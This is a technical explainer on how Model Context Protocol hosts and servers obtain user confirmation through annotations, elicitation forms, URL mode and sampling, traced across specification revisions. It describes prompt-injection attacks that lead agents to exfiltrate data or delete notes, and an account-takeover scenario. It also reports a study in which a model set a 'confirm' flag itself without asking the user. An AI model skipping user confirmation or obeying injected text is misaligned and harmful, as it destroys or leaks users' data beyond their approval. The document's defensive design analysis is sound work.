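| `send_message` | Yes | Yes | Yes | Ask the user |

If the model called `fetch_page` again at the end, the host would have to ask the user about that call too, because a web address can carry part of a private note. The host allowed an earlier call to the same tool without asking. No fixed label on `fetch_page` could produce both decisions, though the host could learn from a label that the tool brings in outside text and can send data out.

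The March post quotes a reader of Simon Willison's newsletter who proposed labels for these properties: `reads_private_data`, `sees_untrusted_content` and `can_exfiltrate`. A host could use them to tighten its approvals after the model had read something untrusted, though they wouldn't make the model better at resisting an injected instruction. A dishonest server could also leave out a label, so the host wouldn't know that all three properties were present. Companies can reduce this risk by assigning the labels themselves for the servers they approve.

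A more immediate obstacle is that around half of all tools have no annotations. A cautious host has to treat each of these tools as both a source of untrusted text and a possible route for data to leave. A session with a few ordinary servers would therefore meet both conditions almost immediately. Once the session included a private note, the host would ask the user to confirm nearly every call, and users would soon stop reading the prompts.

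The post describes a split among the people who would have to adopt such a system. Companies want many more annotations than exist today, while developers of autonomous agents regard confirmations as friction and prefer sandboxes. The developers' preference makes sense for agents that can run arbitrary commands. A single injected instruction can make such an agent send data out, whether its command tool came from an MCP server or was built into the host. A built-in tool may have no MCP annotation to consult, but restricting the agent's network access protects the user in both cases.

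## How a server asks the user to confirm through a form

If a host has no confirmation prompt, marking `delete_note` as destructive doesn't protect the note. The notes server can still use elicitation to ask the user to confirm. In form mode, the user sees the question with a short form to fill in, while URL mode sends the user to a web page.

### The messages in a `delete_note` confirmation

Under revision 2026-07-28 of the Model Context Protocol specification, a client that supports elicitation MUST declare that support on every request. An empty `elicitation` object, like the one in the first `delete_note` call above, means the host supports only forms. Servers MUST NOT use a mode the client hasn't declared.

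Suppose the model has confused two notes and asks to delete `n-204`, the final version of the talk. The server looks up the note and, before deleting anything, answers the call with a question:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 7,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "confirm_delete": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "form",
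          "message": "Permanently delete the note \"Talk, final version\"?",
          "requestedSchema": {
            "type": "object",
            "properties": {
              "confirm": { "type": "boolean", "title": "Delete this note" }
            },
            "required": ["confirm"]
          }
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k1.9fA2c7..."
  }
}
```

The schema describes the form, which here has one checkbox. A form can contain text, numbers, yes-or-no fields and lists of choices, but no fields nested inside other fields. The server chose the label `confirm_delete` so that it can find the answer later, and only the server reads the `requestState` string.

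This result ends the first request. The user reads the title, realises that it is the wrong note, leaves the box unticked and presses Submit. The host then makes the call again with the answer attached:

```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "delete_note",
    "arguments": { "note_id": "n-204" },
    "inputResponses": {
      "confirm_delete": {
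        "action": "accept",
        "content": { "confirm": false }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k1.9fA2c7..."
  }
}
```

The example leaves out the `_meta` block, which the retry needs as much as the first call did. The retry MUST have a new `id`, and the host MUST return `requestState` exactly as it received it. The server sees that `confirm` is false, keeps the note and returns an ordinary result that tells the model so:

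```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 8,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "complete",
    "content": [
      { "type": "text", "text": "The user chose to keep this note. Nothing was deleted." }
    ],
    "isError": false
  }
}
```

Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* defines this question-and-retry pattern. In earlier revisions, the server sent a request to the host during the call and waited for the reply. Now the retry contains everything the server needs, so a company can run many copies of a server without shared storage, and any copy can handle the retry.

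If the user ignores the form, the host may never retry, and the server MUST NOT assume that it will. The note remains as long as the server changed nothing before asking. The tool's code can run from the top on both the first call and the retry, as django-stateless-mcp's *Recipe* (2026) explains for servers built with the Django web framework. Code that moved the note to a bin before asking would do so without approval, and would try to move it again on the retry.

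### Why "accept" can mean no

The `action` field records what the user did with the form, and `content` holds what they entered. "Accept" means the user submitted the form, whatever they answered.

| What the user does | `action` | `confirm` | What the server should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticks the box and submits | accept | true | Delete the note |
| Leaves the box unticked and submits | accept | false | Keep it |
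| Presses Decline | decline | Usually absent | Keep it, and perhaps offer an alternative |
| Closes the form | cancel | Usually absent | Keep it, and perhaps ask again later |

A server that checks only for "accept" would delete the note in the second row, although the user had answered no. Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation*, a guide for the official Python SDK, avoids this with an example tool that deletes a folder only if the user submitted the form and the confirmation field is true. The tool handles the other three outcomes separately.

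Decline and cancel both leave the note in place, but a user who declines has made a decision, while one who cancels may have pressed Escape or clicked outside the dialog without reading the question. Asking again later is reasonable after a cancellation, but it pressures a user who has declined. The protocol doesn't prevent this, since a server MAY repeat its question on several attempts at the same request. The Python SDK's client stops after ten rounds by default.

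According to the Python guide, a refusal is not an error. But in the SDK's simplest confirmation method, which Model Context Protocol's *Dependencies* describes, declining makes the call fail with an error the model can read. The tool doesn't run, so the note isn't deleted, but a model could treat this error like any other and call `delete_note` again, which would show the user the same form. A plain result saying that the user refused seems less likely to lead to another call.

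### A box that is already ticked

A server can give a form field a default value, and hosts that support defaults SHOULD fill it in. If the notes server added `"default": true` to `confirm`, the form would open with the box ticked. A user who pressed Submit without reading would then send the same answer as one who had thought about it. Because people so often approve prompts unread, this makes the confirmation nearly useless, but the elicitation page has no rule against it.

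A default can also turn a missing answer into a yes. In the Python SDK, giving a field a default makes it optional. If `confirm` defaults to true and the host submits the form without it, the SDK fills in the default when it checks the answer, and the server receives `confirm` as true. ExMCP, an Elixir library, has a testing mode that automatically accepts every form with the values its schema suggests, so the server would delete the note if the default were true and keep it if the default were false.

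The developer should therefore make the field required and either leave out the default or set it to false. A list of "Keep" and "Delete" with no default may be better, because the user has to pick one, and neither answer depends on what an unticked box means.

### What each side owes the user

| Who | Duty | Keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Host | Make clear which server is asking | MUST |
| Host | Provide clear decline and cancel options | MUST |
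| Host | Let the user review and change the answers before sending them | MUST |
| Host | Make clear what the server is asking for and why | SHOULD |
| Host | Let the user decline at any time | SHOULD |
| Host | Check the answers against the schema | SHOULD |
| Server | Use a form to ask for passwords, keys, access tokens or payment credentials | MUST NOT |
| Server | Handle refusals, cancellations and failures by the host | MUST |
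| Server | Tie the question to the client and the user | MUST |
| Server | Check that the answers match the schema | SHOULD |

A host's duties are stricter for forms than for its own confirmation prompts, where every rule is a SHOULD. A host that supports forms must let the user refuse the server's question, although letting them refuse the tool call that led to it is only a SHOULD. These duties apply only to hosts that declare the elicitation capability, which is optional.

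The table covers declining twice, once with MUST and once with SHOULD. The two rules are compatible if they mean that the host must provide the buttons and should keep them available throughout, including when a server asks several questions in a row.

The ban on sensitive information covers secrets and credentials that grant access or authorize transactions. A payment server may use a form to ask "Pay invoice 118?" because the answer is not a secret, but it must not use one to ask for the card's security code. Servers may request names and email addresses, provided the user can review the request and decline.

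The duty to handle refusals is vague. The elicitation page gives examples, such as offering alternatives after a decline, but only as advice, without the capitalized keywords that mark requirements. Nothing on the page forbids a server to carry out the action anyway. Few developers would take "handle" to permit this, but a rule that a server MUST NOT perform an action the user has just refused would be short and much easier to test.

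### Tying the answer to the question

The server may keep no state between the two calls, so it can use `requestState` to store what it needs for the second. For example, the notes server might record which note it requested confirmation for and when. The host holds this string while the user decides, so a faulty or malicious host could alter it or send it back with a different call.

Servers MUST therefore treat the string as if an attacker controlled it. If the string influences authorization, access to data or what the program does, the server MUST protect the string's integrity and MUST reject any string that fails the check. Servers usually do this with a cryptographic code that only someone with the server's secret key can produce. The server may skip this protection only if tampering could do nothing worse than make the request fail.

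An unaltered string can still turn up in the wrong place. To limit reuse, servers SHOULD include three further items in the protected string and check them when it returns:

- the user who made the request, so that one person's confirmation doesn't work for another
- a short expiry time
- an identifier for the original request, such as the tool's name and a digest of its arguments

The last item matters most for `delete_note`. Without it, a confirmation for deleting the old draft could be sent back with a call that deletes the tax records. The identity check is only a SHOULD here, but according to the elicitation page, servers MUST tie their questions to the client and user, so a server that asks for confirmation should treat the check as required.

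These checks don't stop someone from using the same confirmation twice before it expires, which matters most for payments. If a server must accept a given state only once, it MUST enforce that itself, for example by recording the confirmations it has already used. Keeping this record requires the server to store data between calls.

The Python SDK's standard server class does most of this automatically. According to Model Context Protocol's *Multi-round-trip requests*, the SDK encrypts the string and ties it to the tool, its arguments and, where it can identify one, the user. The string has a lifetime of 600 seconds, which restarts with each round. A user who takes eleven minutes to answer has to start again, but nothing has been deleted in the meantime.

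The SDK's built-in confirmation mechanism also ties each answer to the exact question the user saw. In the folder example, the question states how many files the folder contains. If a colleague adds a file while the user is deciding, the wording changes, and the server asks again rather than applying the old answer to the new contents. The notes server would get the same protection if a note's title changed, but not if its text changed, unless the question also included something that depended on the text.

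The SDK most often rejects a retry because of mismatched keys, not an attack. By default, each server process generates its own secret key when it starts, so a retry fails the check if it reaches another copy of the server, or the same one after a restart. Companies that run several copies need to give them a shared key. The SDK's low-level server class doesn't protect the string until the developer turns protection on. The Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body to which Anthropic donated MCP, notes that developers still have to decide how to manage keys, how to handle reuse and how large the string can get.

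Protecting `requestState` doesn't protect the answer, which travels in a separate field that the host fills in. A valid `requestState` shows that the server issued it for this call, but a host could still attach a yes the user never gave.

### When the host cannot show the form

If the host hasn't declared support for forms, the server can't send its question and must either delete the note without confirmation or refuse to delete it. Yao and colleagues point out that the specification has no rule for which it should do.

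Under a general rule, if processing a request requires a capability the client didn't declare, the server MUST return error -32021 with a list of what is missing. A server whose developer considers confirmation a requirement must therefore return this error instead of deleting. But if the developer regards confirmation as a courtesy to users whose hosts support it, deletion doesn't "require" elicitation, and the server can go ahead without breaking the rule.

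Software guidance also differs on what should happen when a client doesn't support forms. The Python SDK's built-in confirmations refuse the call with error -32021. The Ruby SDK also raises an error, according to *Elicitation*, Model Context Protocol's guide to the feature. Cloudflare (2026), whose SDK lets developers build agents that act as hosts, explains that an agent with no code for handling forms declares no support, which "lets the server use its fallback". For servers behind its MCP gateway, AWS recommends a fallback "such as using default values or skipping the operation".

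For `delete_note`, the two fallbacks AWS suggests could have opposite results, since skipping the operation keeps the note and using a default of true deletes it. django-stateless-mcp more usefully distinguishes forms by their purpose. If a form only collects missing details, such as a customer's email address, the tool should still work when the model has supplied them as ordinary inputs, but if the form confirms a deletion and the host can't ask a person, the tool should never delete.

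That seems the right rule for anything the user can't undo. Its drawback is that the server can't detect approval given through the host's own prompt, so it will refuse even when the user has already approved. The user then needs another host or another way to delete the note, which is annoying but easier to fix than a lost note. If the tool's effects are reversible, proceeding may be the better choice.

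### What an answer proves

The server writes the question, so a dishonest server can ask "Tidy up your old notes?" and delete all of them when the user says yes. The user agreed to a tidy-up, not to the deletion.

Hosts can make such questions somewhat easier to judge. Under the current revision, a server can ask only in reply to a request from the host, so the host knows which tool the model called and with which inputs. The host could show "`delete_note`, `n-204`" beside the server's wording. It should also identify the server by the name or address under which the user added it, because the name a server reports for itself is unverified, and the Model Context Protocol advises against relying on it for security decisions.

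An honest server can't tell whether a person answered its form. The response contains an action and the submitted values, but nothing that shows who chose them. Model Context Protocol's *elicitation*, a reference page for the Python SDK, says that if the client is an agent, it might handle the request by asking the user or by "automatically generating a response".

Claude Code lets users set up hooks, small programs that run at certain events, and django-stateless-mcp notes that these can answer elicitations automatically. Runloop's *Type Alias ElicitationHookSpecificOutput* documents the format of such a hook's reply, which can accept, decline or cancel. Automatic answers have good uses, such as automated tests or a policy that declines every deletion overnight.

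An automatic yes is harder to reconcile with the specification. Hosts MUST let users review and change their answers before sending them, and a host that generates an answer and sends it at once doesn't. A user who wrote a hook to accept every form has arguably made that choice in advance, but they agreed only to a general rule and may never learn that it covered the final version of the talk. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* offers weak support for answering confirmations automatically. It describes the client as gathering input "from the user or other sources", but that phrase also has to cover requests that don't concern the user, such as asking the host's model for some text.

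An accepted form is therefore good evidence of a human decision only if the server's operator knows how the host behaves. A company that controls both the server and the host can check this, but the developer of a public server can't, and may prefer to have users sign in to a web page to approve actions with serious consequences.

### Why a `confirm` input is weaker

Some servers instead include a `confirm` flag in the tool's inputs and return an error message with instructions for the model to set it. This looks much like the form, since both end with a `confirm` field set to true.

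| | `confirm` as a tool input | `confirm` as a form answer |
|---|---|---|
| Who normally supplies it? | The model | The user, through the host |
| Is it in the tool schema the model reads? | Yes | No |
| When can it arrive? | With the first call | On the retry, after the server has asked |
| What can supply it without a person? | Any model that calls the tool | A host that answers automatically |

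Yao and colleagues tested the `confirm` flag on their notes server. When the user asked for a deletion, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash set the flag to true on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server had asked for it and without consulting the user. The same model never carried out a planted deletion, so the result doesn't come from its being unusually easy to trick. The flag was listed in the tool's schema, and the model filled it in like any other input.

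The flag did little more against prompt injection. Without it, every attempt succeeded. With it, models still set the flag and deleted the note in 127 of 169 attempts (75%) when the planted text didn't mention the flag, and in 172 of 175 (98%) when it did. An attacker who knows about the flag can therefore remove almost all of its protection.

A more elaborate version returns a preview with a one-time code and deletes the note only when the model calls again with that code. The second call shows that the model received the preview, which may help it notice a mistake. Yao and colleagues rightly put this version in the same category as the flag, because the model can send the code back without showing the preview to anyone.

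The Python SDK lets a developer use a `confirm` parameter without letting the model set it. The developer links the parameter to a function that asks the user, and the SDK leaves the parameter out of the schema it sends to the host. The model sees a `delete_note` tool that takes only a note ID, and if a call includes a value for `confirm` anyway, the SDK ignores it. The function can skip the question when there is nothing to lose, as the folder example does for empty folders.

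Some servers use both methods, asking the user through a form if the host supports forms and accepting the flag if it doesn't. In a host without forms, the flag is the user's only protection, even if human confirmation is promised in the server's documentation.

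## How a server sends the user to a web page

Anything the user types into a form passes through the host, which may log it or send it to the model. Under revision 2026-07-28 of the specification, servers MUST use URL mode for secrets that forms must not collect, such as passwords and card details. In this mode, the server supplies a web address, the user opens it in a browser, and the host receives no information about the interaction except the address.

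### Why these interactions bypass the host

URL mode comes from proposal SEP-1036. In *URL Mode Elicitation for secure out-of-band interactions*, Barbettini and Dawson (2025) argued that without it developers would resort to insecure practices such as requesting API keys, the passwords that programs use, through ordinary forms. They also did not want to make every host comply with PCI, the card industry's security standard for software that processes card payments.

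Signing in to other services is harder to arrange. Suppose a server manages the user's code on GitHub. The host has an access token for the server, but the server needs a different token for GitHub. If the host obtained the GitHub token and gave it to the server, the server would be forwarding a token issued to the host. The specification forbids this practice, called token passthrough. According to the Model Context Protocol's security guidance, one problem is that the server's requests might appear in GitHub's logs as coming from the wrong party.

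In URL mode, the user signs in to GitHub in the browser, and GitHub issues a token directly to the server, which MUST NOT send it to the host. The host keeps a token for the server, and the server keeps a separate one for GitHub. Barbettini (2026) writes in *URL Elicitation deep dive*, "The MCP server is not a magical tunnel!" Signing in to the MCP server itself uses a separate authorization process, not URL mode.

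This protects the user's secrets from the host and the model, but not from whoever runs the web page. A dishonest server could link to a convincing fake payment page, so most of the host's duties concern the page's address.

### A request for a deposit

The guide to the official Python SDK from Model Context Protocol has an example in which a restaurant takes a deposit of 20 euros. Its code works only with revision 2025-11-25 and earlier. Under the current revision, the server would answer the model's `pay_deposit` call with something like this:

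```json
{
  "jsonrpc": "2.0",
  "id": 21,
  "result": {
    "resultType": "input_required",
    "inputRequests": {
      "deposit": {
        "method": "elicitation/create",
        "params": {
          "mode": "url",
          "url": "https://pay.example.com/deposit/b-7316",
          "message": "A 20 EUR deposit confirms your booking."
        }
      }
    },
    "requestState": "k1.Zt80qe..."
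  }
}
```

If the host supports only forms, the server has to refuse the call or take the deposit some other way.

### What the host does with the address

According to the elicitation page from Model Context Protocol, the host has four absolute duties when it handles the address:

1. It MUST NOT fetch the page, or any metadata about it, in advance.
2. It MUST show the user the full address.
3. It MUST NOT open the page without the user's explicit consent.
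4. It MUST open the page in a way that keeps the host and the model from inspecting the content or what the user types.

The first rule forbids the link previews that many chat programs generate, because the host would have to contact an address chosen by the server before the user had agreed to anything. Barbettini and Dawson also warn of server-side request forgery, in which an attacker gets a program to send requests to places the attacker can't reach directly. Without the rule, an attacker could make a host running inside a company's network contact an internal system.

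The host must also clearly display the domain the address leads to before the user consents. The Agent Client Protocol, a separate standard whose elicitation rules are based on this revision of MCP, likewise requires clients to display the target host and get consent.

The fourth rule limits the choice of browser. On an iPhone, the specification allows `SFSafariViewController`, which keeps the page separate from the app that opened it, but not `WKWebView`, which lets the app read the page. By the same reasoning, a host shouldn't open the payment page in a browser that the model operates.

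A full address can still mislead the user. `https://pay.example.com.deposits.example/b-7316` starts with the restaurant's payment domain but belongs to whoever owns `deposits.example`. Hosts therefore SHOULD highlight the domain. They also SHOULD warn about suspicious addresses, such as those containing Punycode, which encodes characters from other alphabets in domain names. A Cyrillic "а" looks the same as a Latin "a", so two different domains can appear identical. Many legitimate sites also have names in other alphabets, which may be why hosts are told to warn about these addresses rather than block them.

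Barbettini and Dawson's proposal allows only encrypted (HTTPS) addresses, but under the specification servers SHOULD use HTTPS outside development and are not required to. Under the security guidance for addresses used to sign in to an MCP server, hosts MUST reject dangerous address types, such as `javascript:`, and MUST NOT open an address through a command shell, which could run part of it as a command. A careful developer would apply these rules here as well.

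### What the server may put in the address

The server MUST NOT put sensitive information about the user, including personal data, in the address. The host can read the address but not the page, and the browser will probably keep the address in its history. The address can include the booking number `b-7316`, but not the guest's name or email address.

The address also MUST NOT be pre-authenticated, meaning that opening it must not give access to a protected resource without further checks. Otherwise a malicious host could use the link to impersonate the user. The user may have to sign in an extra time, but a copied link is much less useful to anyone else.

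Links elsewhere in a request were more controversial. The draft Barbettini posted on GitHub (nbarbettini, 2025) stated that URLs MUST NOT appear in any other field. A reviewer, pcarleton, objected that hosts enforcing this would reject legitimate requests, such as a form for editing an email that contains links. The specification now states that servers SHOULD NOT put links intended for clicking in a form, and hosts SHOULD NOT make them clickable. A user can still copy such a link into a browser, where the host's duties for opening addresses offer no protection.

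### What "accept" means

When the user agrees to open the page, the host opens it and sends the `pay_deposit` call again with this answer and the unchanged `requestState`:

```json
"inputResponses": {
  "deposit": { "action": "accept" }
}
```

The answer has no `content`, because the user gave the host no data. "Accept" means only that the user agreed to open the page. They may not have entered a card number yet, and they could still close the browser or have the card refused. A server that confirmed the booking on "accept" could therefore reserve a table without receiving a deposit.

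The server has to get the outcome from the payment provider, either from an automatic notice or by querying the provider. When the retry arrives, the server uses `requestState` or its own records to find the booking and check whether the deposit has arrived. If it has, the server returns an ordinary result. If not, it can hold the request open for a while or return another `input_required` result.

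The specification's diagram shows the host retrying as soon as it has opened the page, with a note that the server may need to wait. But Barbettini and Dawson had designed URL mode so that servers wouldn't wait, because payments can take minutes and some users never finish. A server that doesn't wait has two imperfect options. If it returns only a new `requestState`, the host MAY retry at once, and a client built with the Python SDK could use up its default ten rounds before the user has finished paying. If it sends the address again, the user is asked again to open a page that is already open.

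Hosts SHOULD provide manual controls for retrying or cancelling the call. A host could avoid most of these problems by waiting to retry until the user has paid and pressed a "Continue" button.

In revision 2025-11-25, a server could notify the host when the user had finished. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) records the removal of that notification, because the host now learns the outcome by retrying. But the host may never retry, for instance if the user closes the chat after paying. The server should therefore confirm the booking when the provider reports the payment, without waiting for a retry. It also needs to record that `b-7316` is paid, so that a repeated call doesn't charge the user again.

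The Python guide's example uses a second tool, `confirm_deposit`, to stand in for the provider's report. If a developer copied this into a real server, the model could call the tool itself and receive a reply that the deposit had arrived, even though nobody had paid.

### When someone else opens the page

A web address is easy to pass on, so the person who opens the page may not be the one who made the request. The specification describes how this could lead to an account takeover:

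1. Alice, who is malicious, uses an honest server and starts a request to connect an account at another service.
2. Her host shows her the address and asks for consent. Instead of opening it, she tricks Bob, another user of the same server, into doing so.
3. Bob signs in to the other service and approves the connection, thinking that he is connecting his own account.
4. The server stores the resulting token under Alice's name, and she can now reach Bob's account through the server.

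The host's display duties don't protect Bob. Alice's host showed the correct address, and Bob's host, if he was using one, wasn't involved in the request. The domain is genuine, so Bob could inspect the address carefully and find nothing wrong.

Only the server can prevent this, and it MUST ensure that the user who started the request is the one who completes the sign-in. In the specification's example, the server sends the browser to one of its own pages, which uses the browser's session cookie to check that the signed-in user is the one who made the tool call. If so, the server redirects the browser to the other service. If Bob opens Alice's link, the check fails before he can approve anything.

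Barbettini and Dawson call for checks at the beginning and end of the process. The second check matters because Alice could pass the first one herself and then send Bob the address of the next page. The server also can't rely on an unverified identity from the host or the user, such as an email address typed into the chat. If the server has no web page where it can check a cookie, it needs another way to compare the two users.

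It is less clear how this applies to payments. The server MUST verify the identity of whoever opens the page before accepting any information, but the capitalised rule that this person must be the one who started the request refers to sign-in. Barbettini and Dawson extend that rule to every URL request, in lower case. On their reading, if an employee books a table and the finance department pays, someone in finance would have to start a new request. This is inconvenient, but it stops one user from tricking another into paying for a dinner. A restaurant that takes bookings without accounts has a bigger problem because it has no established identity to compare.

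### Why addresses have stricter display rules than tool inputs

| | Web address | Tool inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Does the host have to show it? | MUST | SHOULD |
| Does it have to be complete? | Yes | Not stated |
| Does the user have to agree first? | MUST | SHOULD, at least for sensitive operations |
| Who writes it? | The server | The model |
| Where does it go? | To the user's browser | To the server |

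The specification gives no reason for the difference, so any explanation is an inference. Length may be part of the reason, since most addresses fit in a dialog box, while the message to the supplier in the earlier example had 3,000 characters and an attachment. It can't be the whole reason, because sign-in addresses are often long, and a local server's launch command, which hosts must also show without truncation, can be even longer.

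Frequency probably matters more. A user may connect an account once and pay a deposit now and then, while an agent calls tools all day. But prompt fatigue is a weaker argument against requiring a display than against requiring a prompt.

The maintainers may also have found the address rule easier to impose. An address is a single string, so a tester can check whether the host shows all of it, but people could disagree about what counts as showing all of a nested input or an encoded file. In the review of URL mode, pcarleton considered how the project could enforce a MUST before recommending softer wording for links in forms. URL mode was also new and optional, so strict rules for it didn't make any existing host noncompliant.

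These reasons don't make hidden inputs any less dangerous than hidden parts of an address. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes an approval dialog that cuts off a file name just before the harmful part. It recommends that approval dialogs show the exact tool call and its parameters in full, and that hosts limit how often they ask for approval.

The current rules are uneven, as the deposit shows. The host must show every character of `https://pay.example.com/deposit/b-7316`, which doesn't contain the price. If the restaurant instead used a tool with an `amount` input to charge a card it had on file, the host would only be advised to show the user the amount before sending the call.

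## How the obligations changed between revisions

The rule that a host must show a full web address was added only in November 2025, while the weaker rule on tool inputs has been there since the protocol's first version. This table gives the keyword for seven of the host's duties in each revision of the specification. A dash means the revision didn't yet have the feature.

| Duty | 2024-11-05 | 2025-03-26 | 2025-06-18 | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
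|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let a human deny tool calls | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Show the tool inputs | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Distrust annotations, except from trusted servers | – | MUST | MUST | MUST | MUST |
| Identify the server that asks a question | – | – | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
| Let users edit their answers to a form | – | – | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
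| Show the full web address | – | – | – | MUST | MUST |
| Let a human review sampling requests | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD (deprecated) |

Only two of these duties, identifying the server and letting users edit their answers, have changed keyword since they first appeared. Both became absolute requirements in revision 2025-11-25.

### Tool confirmation since 2024

The tools page in revision 2024-11-05 of the Model Context Protocol already contained all six rules about what a host shows or asks, and their wording is the same in revision 2026-07-28. The only new item in the current list of security advice for clients concerns references between schemas.

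Under the first revision, a host had only a tool's name, description and input schema to decide whether an operation was sensitive. Revision 2025-03-26 added annotations, including a hint for destructive tools. But the Model Context Protocol's tools page doesn't mention annotations in its rule on confirming sensitive operations.

The revision that introduced annotations also required hosts to distrust them, so no revision has let hosts simply trust them. The rule on full addresses was also a MUST from the revision that introduced its feature. By contrast, making confirmation prompts a MUST would affect every existing host that approves calls automatically. That may be why the maintainers have not changed the text, though this is only an inference.

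### From SHOULD to MUST for elicitation

The maintainers tightened the rules for elicitation after hosts had started to support it. Revision 2025-06-18 introduced the feature, with a note that its design might change. Its elicitation page recommended that hosts make clear which server was asking, let users review and change their answers, and offer clear ways to decline and cancel. Five months later, all of these were absolute requirements. Other rules on the page changed less evenly.

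| Rule for elicitation | 2025-06-18 | 2025-11-25 | 2026-07-28 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host offers clear decline and cancel options | SHOULD | MUST | MUST |
| Host lets users decline at any time | SHOULD | SHOULD | SHOULD |
| Host implements rate limiting | SHOULD | SHOULD | Not listed |
| Server ties the question to the client and user | Not listed | MUST | MUST |
| Server handles refusals | "should", lower case | "should", lower case | MUST |
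| Server doesn't request sensitive information | MUST NOT, in any elicitation | MUST NOT, in forms | MUST NOT, in forms |

The current specification has two rules on declining, with different keywords. As the first two rows show, both started as a SHOULD, and the maintainers strengthened only one.

A host that had a good reason to leave the server's name off its forms could conform to the June revision but not the November one. Its developer might not have noticed, because the November changelog lists URL mode and default values for form fields but not the change to stricter keywords. The June changelog did record a change from SHOULD to MUST in the rules for how a connection operates, so the November omission looks more like an oversight than a policy of leaving such changes out.

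The changelog also gives no reason for the stricter duties. The most likely explanation is URL mode. The November elicitation page has a single list of things clients MUST do, including displaying the domain of a web address and getting consent before opening it. That duty needed to be strict from the start, and the maintainers may have decided to hold forms to the same standard.

The same revision narrowed the ban on sensitive information. The June page barred servers from requesting such information through elicitation but didn't define "sensitive". The ban could be read to cover personal details, yet one of the page's examples asked for a name, an email address and an age. The November text limits the term to secrets and credentials, and directs servers to collect those through a web page instead.

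This change removed a contradiction and gave servers a safer way to collect passwords. But the ban apparently doesn't cover other private information, such as a medical condition, which is neither a secret key nor a credential. Users then have to rely on reading the question and declining to answer, which is one reason the stricter display requirements matter.

### Questions only in reply to a request

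Until 2026, a server could in principle show the user a form when the user hadn't asked for anything. The older rules for HTTP connections let a server send its own requests on an optional stream, and these requests SHOULD be unrelated to anything the client was doing at the time.

In February 2026, Model Context Protocol's *Require Server requests to be associated with Client requests* proposed to forbid servers from sending unprompted requests for elicitation or for sampling, in which a server asks the host's model for text. One argument was that users would understand that a question had come from something they had started. Another was that the host could make a better decision about providing information if the purpose of the request was clear. A scan of GitHub found only one project that sent such requests, a contrived example by the proposal's author, so the practical effect on existing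 servers was small.

Revision 2026-07-28 goes further and removes the server's ability to send requests. A server now returns its question in the result of a call, and the host retries the call with the answer. A badly behaved server can still return too many questions, but only in response to requests from the host.

The change also gives users more time to answer. In the older design, the tool call stayed open while the user considered the question, and equipment between the host and server could cut the connection before the answer arrived. Now no request stays open, so the user can answer at any time while the server's saved state remains valid.

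The maintainers removed sessions too, so a host declares its support for elicitation on every request instead of once at the start. They also added that servers MUST handle refusals, cancellations and failures by the host. This improves confirmations, even though "handle" is vague.

The same revision removed the elicitation page's advice that hosts limit the rate of questions. Model Context Protocol's 2026 changelog doesn't mention the deletion. The new design may have made the advice seem unnecessary, because a host can stop a series of questions by not retrying. However, sampling requests now travel the same way, and a draft of the 2026 page, Model Context Protocol's *Sampling*, still recommends rate limiting. The advice may have a separate purpose there, since each sampling request uses the host's model and costs money.

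Host developers should keep a limit because a server can ask something new on every retry, and people who face many prompts tend to stop reading them.

### Sampling and its review rule

Suppose the notes server offers a `summarise_notes` tool but has no language model of its own. With sampling, it can send the notes and a prompt to the host and receive a summary from the host's model. The server's developer doesn't need an account with a model provider, and the host chooses the model.

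The review rule in Model Context Protocol's *Sampling* (2024) resembles the one for tools. A human who can deny sampling requests SHOULD always be in the loop. Applications SHOULD also make requests easy to review, let users view and edit the prompt before the model receives it, and show them the response before the server receives it.

These rules go further than those for tool calls, where no rule lets the user edit the inputs or review the result. Reviewing the response matters because a server could write a prompt that draws out private information. A server can also request that the host add context from every connected server to the prompt, but the host may ignore the request, and the maintainers have deprecated the option.

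Revision 2025-11-25 let the server supply tools for the model to use during sampling. According to the sampling page from Model Context Protocol, this typically works as a loop:

1. The server sends a prompt and a list of tools.
2. The model asks to use one or more of the tools, and the host passes this back to the server.
3. The server runs the tools and sends a new sampling request with their results.
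4. The model answers or asks for more tools.

The server runs these tools itself, and they don't have to appear in its ordinary tool list. The host sends no separate `tools/call` request for them, so a confirmation prompt shown only before tool calls would miss them, which leaves the review rule for sampling as the user's main protection.

The maintainers didn't change that rule, but the tool loop greatly increases the number of decisions users face. A diagram in the Model Context Protocol's 2026 draft shows four approvals for a request for the weather in London and Paris: the prompt, the model's tool calls, the continuation with the results, and the final text. Both sides SHOULD limit the number of rounds, but even a short loop can require more attention than most users will give it.

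The need for human review became one of the arguments for dropping sampling. In *Deprecate Roots, Sampling, and Logging*, Van Gent (2026) wrote that few hosts supported sampling, although it had been available since 2024. A correct implementation needed human approval, a way to choose models and, since late 2025, support for the tool loop. Servers that need a model can call a provider directly.

Van Gent expects the change to improve security, because sampling creates opportunities for prompt injection and data extraction. That seems right for the host, whose model would no longer answer prompts written by servers. But the user would also lose the chance to review those prompts. If the notes server itself sends the notes to a model provider, the host can't show the user the prompt, and the user may never learn which company received the notes.

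### Which revision's duties apply

A host and a server don't have to move to a new revision at the same time. The documentation from Model Context Protocol divides revisions into two eras. Legacy revisions, up to 2025-11-25, open with a handshake, while modern ones, starting with 2026-07-28, state the version on every request. Software that supports both is called dual-era. The combination determines which revision applies:

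| | Legacy server | Dual-era server | Modern server |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Legacy host** | A legacy revision | A legacy revision | Fails |
| **Dual-era host** | A legacy revision | 2026-07-28 | 2026-07-28 |
| **Modern host** | Fails | 2026-07-28 | 2026-07-28 |

Modelcontextprotocol.info's *Versioning*, a copy of an older page, states that under the legacy revisions the two sides MUST agree on one version for the whole session. Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* explains that a dual-era server then follows the rules of that version. If a host and the notes server agree on 2025-06-18, the host SHOULD identify the server on a form but doesn't have to. The server also has no URL mode and must not request sensitive information through elicitation.

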